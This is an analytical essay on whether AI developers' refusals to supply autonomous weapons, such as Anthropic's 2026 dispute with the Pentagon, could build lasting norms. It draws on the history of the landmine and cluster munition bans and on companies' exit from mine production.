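# Can industry refusals build lasting norms against autonomous weapons?

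## What a weapons norm is and how a company could help create one

For much of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions as ordinary weapons. Most states have since renounced the mines, and more than a hundred have renounced cluster munitions. Over the same period, many companies stopped making these weapons and many investors dropped the companies that continued. Could makers of artificial intelligence (AI) help bring about a similar change by refusing to supply autonomous weapons? The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, refused to drop contract limits that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and ended up in a legal fight with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War). In June President Trump ordered agencies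 to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, which observers largely took as a response to that fight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. By December, officials were working to near-term deadlines to set up a military command for autonomous warfare, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

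### The three weapons

An anti-personnel mine is a mine set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The American M14, for example, is a plastic disc small enough to close a hand around. It explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and it can do so years after the army that laid it has left.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many smaller explosives. The CBU-87, which US aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, opens in the air and releases 202 bomblets. Some fail to explode and remain on the ground, where they effectively become mines.

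An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's V2U drone is probably the nearest current example. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. Such a drone would plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike. Both statements can be true, because a weapon only has to select and attack targets on its own to count as autonomous.

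Mines and cluster munitions are kinds of object, and a mine is still a mine in a warehouse, whereas autonomy is a way of operating. The same drone can fly under a pilot's control in the morning and, after a change of settings, hunt for targets on its own in the afternoon.

### Directive 3000.09 and the human-judgment rule

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In November 2026 they were still discussing what could form the basis of a future instrument, Travers (2026) reported in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* ahead of talks in Geneva. The United States has had its own definition since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The current public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

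Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A system that a person watches and can call off is still autonomous, and the department calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a missile that homes in on a column its operator has picked out is semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley for any tank of a certain type is autonomous. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities.

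The central rule concerns design. Designers of both kinds of weapon must make sure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's glossary has no entry for "appropriate", and nothing in the rule obliges a person to approve each attack. The more concrete duties are these:

- Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
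- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before the military fields it.

The main exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack, provided they target materiel and not people.

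The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although people have often thought it did. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited them, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. As recently as June 2026, a department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a human operator.

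Other governments use different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for the 42 states that issued a joint statement in September 2025. The choice of noun matters because a commander can exercise judgment once, when sending the weapon out, whereas control suggests the commander can still influence it afterwards.

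The American directive may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. No revised version was publicly known by early December, though the department may have completed one without releasing it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" requirement into its draft of the annual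 defense bill. If Congress passes that language, the department will no longer be able to drop the requirement on its own.

Analysts disagree about how much to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories. CSIS wants a wider definition that covers any software agent that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the munition that hits those targets. If the definition covers only the drone, an AI developer sells a general tool that somebody else may connect to a weapon. Under the CSIS definition, the targeting software is itself an autonomous weapon, and the company that builds it is hard to distinguish from an arms maker.

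### What a norm is

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct that shapes behaviour even where no one enforces it. Finnemore and Sikkink's much-cited 1998 article, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors "with a given identity". Identity matters because a government that wants other governments to see it as civilised has more to lose from breaking a norm than a militia does.

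Where there is a norm against a weapon, people believe that they ought to hold back, and they blame those who do not. A habit is a regularity in behavior without that belief or blame. Armies gave up the lance, for example, because it had stopped being useful, and nobody would think worse of an army that brought it back.

A treaty binds the states that join it to a fixed text from a fixed date, and they can usually leave by giving notice. States don't formally join or leave a norm, so a government can come under pressure to follow one without having signed anything. A treaty can also exist without a norm behind it, if its members ignore it and nobody minds. Directive 3000.09 is one department's instruction to its own staff, which the department can rewrite, so it is neither a treaty nor, on its own, a norm.

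Researchers cannot directly observe what a government believes it ought to do, so they look at how officials talk when they go against a standard. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which did not join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty on anti-personnel mines, but whose officials explained why they still needed mines in South Korea. The officials would have had no reason to explain this if there were no norm against mines.

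In the same article, Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages and argue that people support it for different reasons at each stage.

1. **Emergence.** Committed individuals and groups, whom the two scholars call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. They act from conviction, and they usually need an organisation to work through.
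2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have come round, others follow quickly, and now mostly for the sake of reputation and standing among their peers. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states. Numbers are not sufficient, though, because some states are critical: without them the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For landmines these were the producing countries, which is why the decision of France and Britain to back the treaty in 1997 carried more weight than the support of a country that had never made a mine.
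3. **Internalization.** People stop arguing about the standard and take it for granted. It passes into law, professional training and bureaucratic routine. Few officers today debate whether medics should have protection in war.

Many proposed norms never reach the tipping point. Later scholars have also objected that the model makes progress look too hard to reverse, since states keep contesting a norm after accepting it and can abandon it. The model has no separate stage for companies. In it, a firm can influence a norm only by acting as a norm entrepreneur, through the professional standards of its engineers, or by changing the calculations of a critical state.

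### How to tell whether a norm lasts

Four kinds of evidence bear on this, and they can point in different directions.

A norm is tested most severely when a government faces an attack and believes the weapon would help. If the government still goes without it, that is informative evidence of the norm's strength. A country with friendly neighbours and no plans for war proves little about the norm by owning no mines.

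How states react to a breach also shows how strong a norm is. The norm is strong if other states condemn the violator, and stronger if the violator's own allies do, since a state gives up nothing by criticizing an enemy. It is a bad sign if allies stay silent or other states copy the violation.

A government that denies using a weapon, or pleads exceptional need, concedes that a standard exists. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about customary law in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, finding that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule tends to confirm the rule. When a government uses the weapon openly and sees no need to justify it, that is a sign that the norm is in danger.

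Finally, few members should leave the treaty. Withdrawals need a separate test because a count of violations would miss them. A state that gives proper notice, waits out the notice period and only then lays mines has broken no treaty obligation. It also matters which states leave and whether others follow.

Autonomous weapons make the first three tests harder to apply. Investigators can identify a mine or a bomblet from its fragments, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. Governments have less need to make excuses for violations that nobody can detect.

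### Exit, refusal and exclusion

Discussions of corporate restraint often treat three different decisions as one. The first, producer exit, is a company's decision to stop making a weapon or its parts. The company shuts down or sells the production line, and to return it would have to replace its tools, staff and contracts.

Refusal is a supplier's decision to withhold a product it still sells from a particular military use. Anthropic's case is an example. The same armed force may still buy the product for translation or logistics, so the limit exists only in contract terms, usage policies and technical safeguards, and the company can reverse it by signing an amendment.

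Investor exclusion is an indirect form of refusal. A bank or pension fund draws up an exclusion list of companies it will not invest in or lend to because of what they make. These institutions have no weapons to withhold, so any influence they have comes through the maker's access to capital and its reputation.

### Four routes from a company's decision to a norm

Denying the capability is the most direct way a refusal can work. The claim is that when a supplier withholds a weapon, a component or a piece of software, the military goes without it, or gets it later, at a higher price or in a worse form. This can work without changing anyone's mind, but it depends on substitution, the replacement of a supplier that refuses with one that does not. How easily that happens depends on how many rivals can make the product, how fast the military can switch, and whether it can build its own. An exclusion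 list can contribute only indirectly, by raising the manufacturer's cost of capital. Denial on its own produces a shortage, which can lead to a norm only if it lasts long enough for armies to learn to plan without the weapon, or for campaigners and diplomats to use the delay.

Stigma is the social disapproval attached to a weapon and to anyone who makes, buys or uses it. A company adds to that disapproval when it gives up revenue and says publicly that the weapon is wrong, because people can see that it acted on its view at its own expense. Leaving the market quietly for lack of orders does not have this effect. A refusal can add to stigma even when another supplier steps in at once, provided that the new supplier then has to justify itself to its staff, customers and lenders. Evidence of stigma would include signs of embarrassment, such as firms hiding or renaming the product, engineers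 turning down the work, and officials avoiding the weapon's name.

A third possibility is that a company's exit changes its lobbying. Manufacturers with sales to protect give governments reasons to resist a ban, such as jobs, cost and technical necessity. A company that has left the business has no such sales, and may come to favour a ban because it would bind the competitors who stayed. If so, exit matters most in the critical states, where the industry influences the defence ministry. Refusal is less likely to have this effect, because the supplier still wants the military's other business. Evidence for this explanation would be companies or trade associations dropping their opposition before the government changes its position, and officials mentioning it when they explain the change.

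The last route is precedent. A company writes a limit into a contract or policy and works under it for some time, which gives lawmakers or diplomats a definition they can copy and some evidence that a military can operate within it. The limit must be precise enough to copy, and the later law should show its influence. The Senate committee's draft borrows a phrase from the Pentagon's own directive in this way, but it is unclear whether a private firm's wording could enter legislation the same way. Precedent can also work against limits. If the standard military AI contract comes to include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the US military use a system for anything the law permits, legislators may take that term as their starting point.

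## How campaigns and treaties made two weapons unacceptable

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats the war wounded and promotes the laws of war, brought national military experts together to discuss how useful anti-personnel mines were. The experts all agreed that the mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and they blamed irregular forces for most of the casualties. But in December 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines.

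### Surgeons, deminers and a campaign

The first people to press for a ban were those who dealt with the injuries. ICRC surgeons who treated Afghans and Cambodians in the 1980s saw that buried mines drive soil and casing fragments up into the leg. This contaminates the wound and often forces surgeons to amputate higher than the blast alone would require. The ICRC pointed out in 1997 that the patients usually lived in poor countries where civil war had wrecked the economy and trained professionals had long since left, so amputees had little prospect of rehabilitation or work.

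Deminers contributed an economic argument to the campaign against landmines. A mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). UN teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and militias laid at least two million. Estimates of the global total were much less reliable. The US State Department estimated 84 million uncleared mines, and the medical article *Antipersonnel mines* cited an estimate of more than 100 million. Deminers later abandoned such totals as guesswork, but the cost comparison did not depend on them.

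In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Their staff included deminers, doctors and former soldiers, so defence ministries could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of war. They asked for a complete ban on using, producing, stockpiling and trading landmines.

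The ICRC moved more slowly. It had held expert meetings on such weapons since the 1970s but called for a total ban only in February 1994, a month after the military experts had told it that armies needed mines. The next year it began a public campaign, its first of this kind, with a potential audience of over 700 million people, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*.

### Whether mines worked

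Governments mostly conceded that mines caused terrible suffering but defended them as indispensable. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes how soldiers used them to protect troops from an advancing enemy or to steer that enemy into a field of fire. As long as diplomats accepted this defence, the humanitarian evidence could justify rules on how to lay mines but not a ban.

The ICRC commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on demining, to examine how mines had performed in 26 conflicts since 1940. He found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. Armies said they laid these mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines, but Blagden found few historical examples of this working. Infantry had often walked through minefields and accepted the losses. Mines also injured the troops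 who laid them and restricted where those troops could move afterwards.

Blagden also undercut the claim that professional armies used mines responsibly. Doctrine required them to mark, map and watch every minefield, but they rarely managed it. They succeeded only in short wars between disciplined armies, when the front was fairly static and there was enough time and money to clear the mines at once.

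The study also covered alternatives to minefields. On one stretch of its border, South Africa had replaced them with harmless sensors connected to explosive charges on posts. When a sensor tripped, a soldier in an armoured post checked what had set it off and decided whether to fire. The operators reported no accidental killings, and they could switch the system off to let farmers and cattle through.

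A group of officers met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusion that the mines' human cost far outweighed their limited usefulness. By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed it. The study has clear weaknesses. The ICRC had already decided to support a ban when it commissioned the work, Blagden could use only open sources, and none of the endorsing officers came from the United States, Russia or China. But defence ministries had never published a systematic study of their own, so they had little evidence to counter it. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

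### The failure in Geneva and the move to Ottawa

The obvious place to negotiate was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Its members nevertheless agreed in October 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind, but armies had not yet fielded these in any numbers, whereas almost every army in the world owned mines. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* treats the bans on blinding lasers and landmines as the two successes against which to measure the campaign on autonomous weapons.

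Over three sessions in 1995 and 1996, CCW members revised the existing protocol on mines. According to the ICRC, governments usually argued either that their preferred mines already complied with the protocol or that the protocol should change until they did. The text of May 1996 reflected this:

- Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find.
- Mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent, and a backup had to disable nearly all the rest within 120 days.
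- Governments could postpone both requirements for nine years.
- The rules now covered civil wars as well as wars between states.

Only the last of these was much of an advance. The protocol encouraged armies to buy self-destructing mines, which aircraft and artillery can scatter in large numbers. The ICRC's officers had warned that armies would use such mines in huge quantities, that nobody could map them, and that civilian casualties would almost certainly rise. Two months after the conference ended, *Anti-landmines Campaign: Not Much Success So Far!* (Jaksic, 1996) counted more than 340 types of landmine, including anti-tank mines, in production in 56 countries.

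Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty came as full participants and others observed. In his closing speech, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all back to sign a finished treaty by the end of 1997, which surprised some of Canada's closest allies. The procedure mattered as much as the deadline, because governments that joined the talks had to accept a ban as the goal, and a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute at the final talks in Oslo in September 1997.

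At Oslo, the United States asked to keep mines in South Korea and to exempt the anti-personnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw during a war. The conference did not require consensus, so the other governments could reject all of these conditions and still adopt a treaty. They refused, and the American delegation withdrew its proposals the day before the conference adopted the text.

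In *Networking for the ban*, Adam Bower uses the structure of the network to explain why other governments did not rally to the American alternative. A few organisations and governments became hubs that the others relied on for information and coordination, partly because they seemed able to get the work done. Their position let them reach everyone else and shape the agenda, and the United States could not gather support for a framing in which mines remained legitimate.

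### What the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits

Members agree never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to assist anyone who does. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear. The treaty allows no reservations. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends.

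The CCW protocol had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Campaigners feared that a government would relabel a mine as, for example, a device for keeping repair crews off a runway, and claim that hurting people was only its secondary purpose. The Ottawa negotiators deleted "primarily". As a concession, they agreed that an anti-handling device, which sets off a mine when someone tries to lift it, does not turn a vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine. Members still disagree about vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can trigger them by accident.

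The treaty's definition of a mine depends on what triggers the explosion. Members may not rig a Claymore, a small charge on legs that sprays steel balls in one direction, to a tripwire, but their soldiers may fire one by hand. The treaty therefore already restricts a device partly by how people operate it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate autonomy. But this kind of rule is hard to verify, because an inspector who finds a Claymore in a depot cannot tell how soldiers will use it.

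### Grafting

The best-known account of how campaigners made land mines unacceptable is *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a 1998 article by the political scientist Richard Price. Price calls the central step grafting. Advocates attach a new norm to one that people already accept, so that rejecting the new norm starts to look like rejecting the old one.

The campaign against mines built on an older rule that hardly any government disputed, that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians. Campaigners argued that the weapon itself broke this rule, however carefully an army laid it, because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, even after the war is over. A second argument drew on another older rule, the ban on unnecessary suffering. The ICRC observed that designers put far more explosive into many mines than they needed to disable a soldier, with 240 grams in a Soviet model compared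 with 9.4 grams in a Canadian one.

Grafting needed evidence as well as logic. Blagden showed that armies rarely fenced and mapped their minefields. After that, generals could no longer credibly argue that minefields discriminate because civilians can see where they are. Price also stressed that campaigners shifted the burden of proof. At first they had to show that mines did too much harm, but by 1997 governments that wanted to keep mines had to explain why.

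An existing norm can also hinder a new one. When governments negotiated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in the 1970s, they considered cluster munitions, which many regarded as particularly inhumane. Yet the 1980 treaty restricted incendiary weapons such as napalm but not cluster munitions. Rosert (2018) attributes the difference to salience, the amount of attention each weapon received. Napalm had become a symbol of the Vietnam War, while few people outside military and medical circles had heard of cluster bombs, even though the United States had dropped enormous numbers of them on Laos.

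Rosert argues in her dissertation that the norms against incendiary weapons and then landmines helped to delay a norm against cluster munitions. Once governments had dealt with one notorious weapon, similar weapons could look acceptable by comparison. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, summarises the dissertation.

### From Lebanon to Oslo

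The 2006 war in Lebanon drew attention to cluster munitions, which had received little before. Israel fired most of its cluster munitions in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already expected. The UN estimated that these weapons scattered up to four million submunitions and left perhaps a million unexploded in villages, orchards and tobacco fields. People who came home after the ceasefire began to step on them or pick them up.

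Evidence from Lebanon also weakened the main technical defence of cluster munitions. One of the submunitions used there, the M85, had a self-destruct device, and its supporters said that only about 1 per cent failed. Britain had bought the same model partly for its reliability. But deminers kept finding unexploded M85s, and researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, estimated the failure rate in Lebanon at around 10 per cent.

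In November 2006 CCW members again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced a separate process. Its organisers copied the Ottawa model, with a small group of lead states working closely with the ICRC and a coalition of campaign groups, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster Munitions*. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty the following year on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. The wording was clever because a government could sign believing that its own munitions did no unacceptable harm, and by the time it had to defend that belief it was already committed to a treaty.

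The dispute over the definition took up much of the next fifteen months. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the process from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, titles its chapter on the final conference in Dublin "define and conquer". The draft's starting definition covered nearly every weapon with explosive submunitions, so a government that wanted to keep one had to propose an exclusion and defend it before delegations that included those of Laos and Lebanon. Several European governments had come hoping to save particular stocks, and most of them failed. On 28 May 2008, two days before the conference ended, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up the two types Britain had been trying to keep, including the M85.

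In return, the allies of the United States won a provision in the Convention on Cluster Munitions that allows members to take part in military operations with non-members who use the weapon, provided that the members do not use it or expressly ask for it themselves. 107 states adopted the text, and 94 signed it in December. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* also gives the figure of 94, but objects to what it describes as a breakaway group. The convention contains the same kind of ban on assistance as the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments have since argued about whether that ban covers investment.

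### The five criteria

British law reproduces the treaty's definition in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). A cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff fall outside it, as do those designed solely for air defence or for electrical and electronic effects. One further exclusion covers some sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions descend over an area and look for a vehicle to hit. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five criteria in the *Convention on cluster munitions*:

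1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which leaves it inert if the self-destruction fails, for example by letting a battery run down.

The first two limit how many submunitions can land in an area and rule out the light, cheap bomblets that did most of the harm in Lebanon. The third requires each submunition to aim at a target. The last two address submunitions that fail to explode. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, which carry two submunitions each, meet all five requirements. The American CBU-105 also uses sensors, but it fails because it releases ten canisters with four warheads each.

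So far, manufacturers have not used this exclusion as a loophole to bring the whole weapon back, though they easily could have. This is largely because a weapon must meet all the criteria, and a buyer can check most of them against a data sheet. Canada wrote the criteria almost unchanged into its criminal law in the *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014).

Campaigners against autonomous weapons can borrow the cluster munition treaty's method, but they would have to argue against the reasoning behind its third criterion. Under that criterion, a SMArt submunition's ability to find a target vehicle after the gun crew has fired, without any further human decision, counts as a protection for civilians.

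### Why a bright line helps

The main alternative to the five criteria was a maximum failure rate. The United States adopted one for itself in 2008, saying that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Even within that limit, a full salvo from one launcher could leave 77 duds, because the launcher fires twelve American M26 rockets and each carries 644 submunitions. At the failure rate found for the M85 in Lebanon, the same salvo would leave more than 770.

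A failure rate is also a poor basis for stigma. Only the weapon's owner can run the tests, the results depend on the ground and the weather, and the public can't tell a reliable bomblet from an unreliable one. Every accusation becomes an argument about data the accused government holds. Under a ban, a photograph of an unexploded bomblet in a field is usually enough to identify a prohibited weapon, and journalists and bank employees can apply the rule as well as an engineer can. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the 1 per cent deadline because it did not yet have enough replacement munitions. It had little difficulty because the limit was its own policy and few people outside the field knew about it.

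A categorical ban also has drawbacks. It prohibits uses that probably endanger no civilians, such as a mapped minefield in an empty valley, and it keeps out governments that might have accepted a partial rule. The campaigners judged that a clear rule would do more good than a vague one, even if the great powers would join only the vague one.

### Why states joined without the great powers

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, finds that support for both treaties spread quickly among governments even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Petrova argues that great-power opposition could even help, because it left the leading role open. Canada, Norway, Austria and New Zealand could win recognition that they would never get from a negotiation run by Washington, and campaigners readily praised governments that moved early. Finnemore and Sikkink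 expected reputation to matter mainly after the tipping point, but in Petrova's account the hope of credit already motivated governments while they were writing the treaties.

In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower examines why the Obama administration announced in 2014 that the United States would follow nearly all of the Mine Ban Treaty without joining it, with an exception for the Korean Peninsula. Bower attributes this to rhetorical entrapment. Clinton had told the UN in 1994 that the world should eventually eliminate anti-personnel mines. Campaigners and members of Congress could then compare each American policy with that statement and demand an explanation for the gap. Successive administrations narrowed the gap to relieve the criticism, but every concession made the remaining exceptions harder to defend.

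Bower's book *Norms Without the Great Powers* extends the argument to other non-members, several of which partly adapted to the ban and said they would eventually support a complete prohibition. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower also warns that some of them use weaker legal rules to avoid the ban. The 1996 CCW protocol, for example, lets a government keep its mines and still say that it obeys international law on them. The United States tried to create a similar option for cluster munitions with a CCW protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. In November 2011 some fifty governments, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, rejected the protocol. The CCW's consensus rule helped the campaigners in this case, because it allowed those governments to block the protocol.

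Entrapment also has limits. The United States was not bound by a treaty banning landmines, so in January 2020 the Trump administration was able to cancel Obama's restrictions and allow American commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world.

### What had changed by 2021

The campaigners publish two annual surveys, *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, which are the main sources for long-term trends. Governments rarely publish comparable figures.

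| By 2021 | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty members | 164 | 110 |
| States producing | 12, down from more than 50 | 16, down from 34 |
| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding 178 million submunitions |
| Exports | Almost no open state trade since the mid-1990s | Restricted by some non-members, including the United States |
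| Recent government use | Confirmed only in Myanmar in 2020–21 | Repeated use by non-members, none confirmed by members |

The surveys count a country as a producer until it renounces production, even if it is not making the weapons. The United States, for example, was again listed among the twelve mine producers because of its 2020 policy, although it had made no anti-personnel mines since 1997.

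The change in exports is the most striking because it included states that never joined the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and the United States all declared moratoria on mine exports. They gave up little money, but they had no legal duty to act. Meanwhile, companies had begun to renounce production, for widely varying reasons.

Use of cluster munitions fell less. Syrian government forces used them heavily from 2012, and they were also used in Ukraine in 2014, in Yemen from 2015 and in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The reactions of governments accused of using them show some stigma. Syria denied using them while continuing to do so. Saudi Arabia's coalition denied for months that it had dropped British-made cluster bombs in Yemen, then admitted it in December 2016 and said it would stop using them.

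Armed groups were the largest gap in the mine ban. Many make their own mines from fertiliser, pipes and cooking pots, and export moratoriums and factory closures cannot prevent this. Twenty years after the Ottawa treaty, an ICRC specialist said that fighters were laying improvised mines faster than deminers could clear them. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but were back above 7,000 in 2020.

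### Did states only give up what they no longer needed?

A sceptic can explain both bans without norms. The Cold War ended, NATO armies no longer had to stop Soviet tanks in Germany, and precision weapons were replacing bombs that saturate an area. On this account, governments took credit for banning two weapons that were already ageing. The list of holdouts fits this explanation rather well. India, Pakistan, Israel, Russia and the two Koreas all faced an enemy across a land border and stayed out of both treaties. When Obama accepted most of the mine ban, he made an exception for the one place where American planners still expected to need mines. Even the ICRC's study supports the sceptic's case, because its central claim was that the mines had never been of much military use.

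The record from the time fits less well with the idea that armies gave up weapons they no longer needed. The experts who met in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended, still called mines irreplaceable. According to the ICRC, the insistence on keeping them during the CCW talks usually came from defence ministries. Two years after the signing, Canada's own defence department was still working out what it had given up. Its *Historical Uses Study* (Friesen, 1999) set out to determine how the loss of anti-personnel mines would affect land operations, and called armies "understandably reluctant" to abandon a weapon that had been part of their doctrine for decades. Britain defended the M85 until the last week in Dublin.

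Military need also explains the timing poorly, since governments had considered cluster munitions in the 1970s but took three more decades to ban them. Nor does it explain why states chose a treaty. An army that has lost interest in a weapon can keep it in storage, which costs little and leaves the option open. Treaty members instead paid to destroy their stocks and could no longer quietly reverse their decision. Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, despite having a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia and a military that had wanted to keep them.

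The two explanations are hard to separate fully, because the campaign changed what governments thought they needed. Blagden's study, for example, gave ministers a reason to doubt the officers who called mines essential. The most defensible reading is that low military need let governments accept the bans, while the campaign made most of them ashamed to own weapons their armies could do without. If so, the norm should be weakest where the need returns. Few treaty members had faced that test before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members bordering Russia then left the mine treaty, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) points out that neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the cluster munitions ban.

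## Why companies stopped making landmines and cluster munitions

The cluster shells that the United States sent to Ukraine in 2023 came from old stocks. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions had made its final delivery six years earlier, and American companies had stopped making anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Campaigners say stigma drove these companies out, while several of the companies cite a lack of orders. The difference matters because a company that quits for lack of orders adds little to the stigma.

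### Tracing the suppliers

No American company built a mine from beginning to end. The Pentagon hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many smaller firms. Workers often assembled the mines in ammunition plants that the Army owned and private companies ran, such as the Louisiana plant operated by Thiokol. A firm that moulded plastic or sold capacitors could supply parts for thousands of mines without thinking of itself as an arms maker.

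The main contractors had been public knowledge since 1993. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named the smaller suppliers for the first time. The researchers' best source was the public court papers from a legal dispute between Accudyne, a Wisconsin mine maker, and the US government from 1993 to 1995. The papers included invoices for parts Accudyne had bought. In April 1990, for example, Accudyne received 6,005 resistor networks from Allen-Bradley for the Volcano, a system that scatters mines. The researchers also used a commercial database of federal contracts and made requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

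The final list had 47 companies in 23 states, whereas the Pentagon had given Congress only 21 names in 1994. The contract values are less reliable than the names, because the database rarely separated anti-personnel mines from anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover. Alliant Techsystems, Accudyne's parent company, won $336 million of mine contracts from 1985 to 1995, but nobody outside the company could tell how much of that was for anti-personnel mines.

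From August 1996, Human Rights Watch wrote to each company it had identified to say that the company was on a list due for publication, and that campaigners would publicise the names and call on shareholders to act. It asked each company to decide, before the list came out, to take no part in producing anti-personnel mines. Companies that agreed would appear separately, as having made a "moral and humanitarian decision", and did not have to admit anything about the past. When a company denied any involvement, the researchers usually sent it copies of the invoices.

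### Motorola's pledge

The letter cited Motorola as the example to follow. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese Type 72 mine with a Motorola chip visible inside. The company began investigating its exports and talking with campaigners. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were also in two American mine systems, the Volcano and the Gator, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an anti-personnel mine. It sent its plants a forty-page manual on applying the policy.

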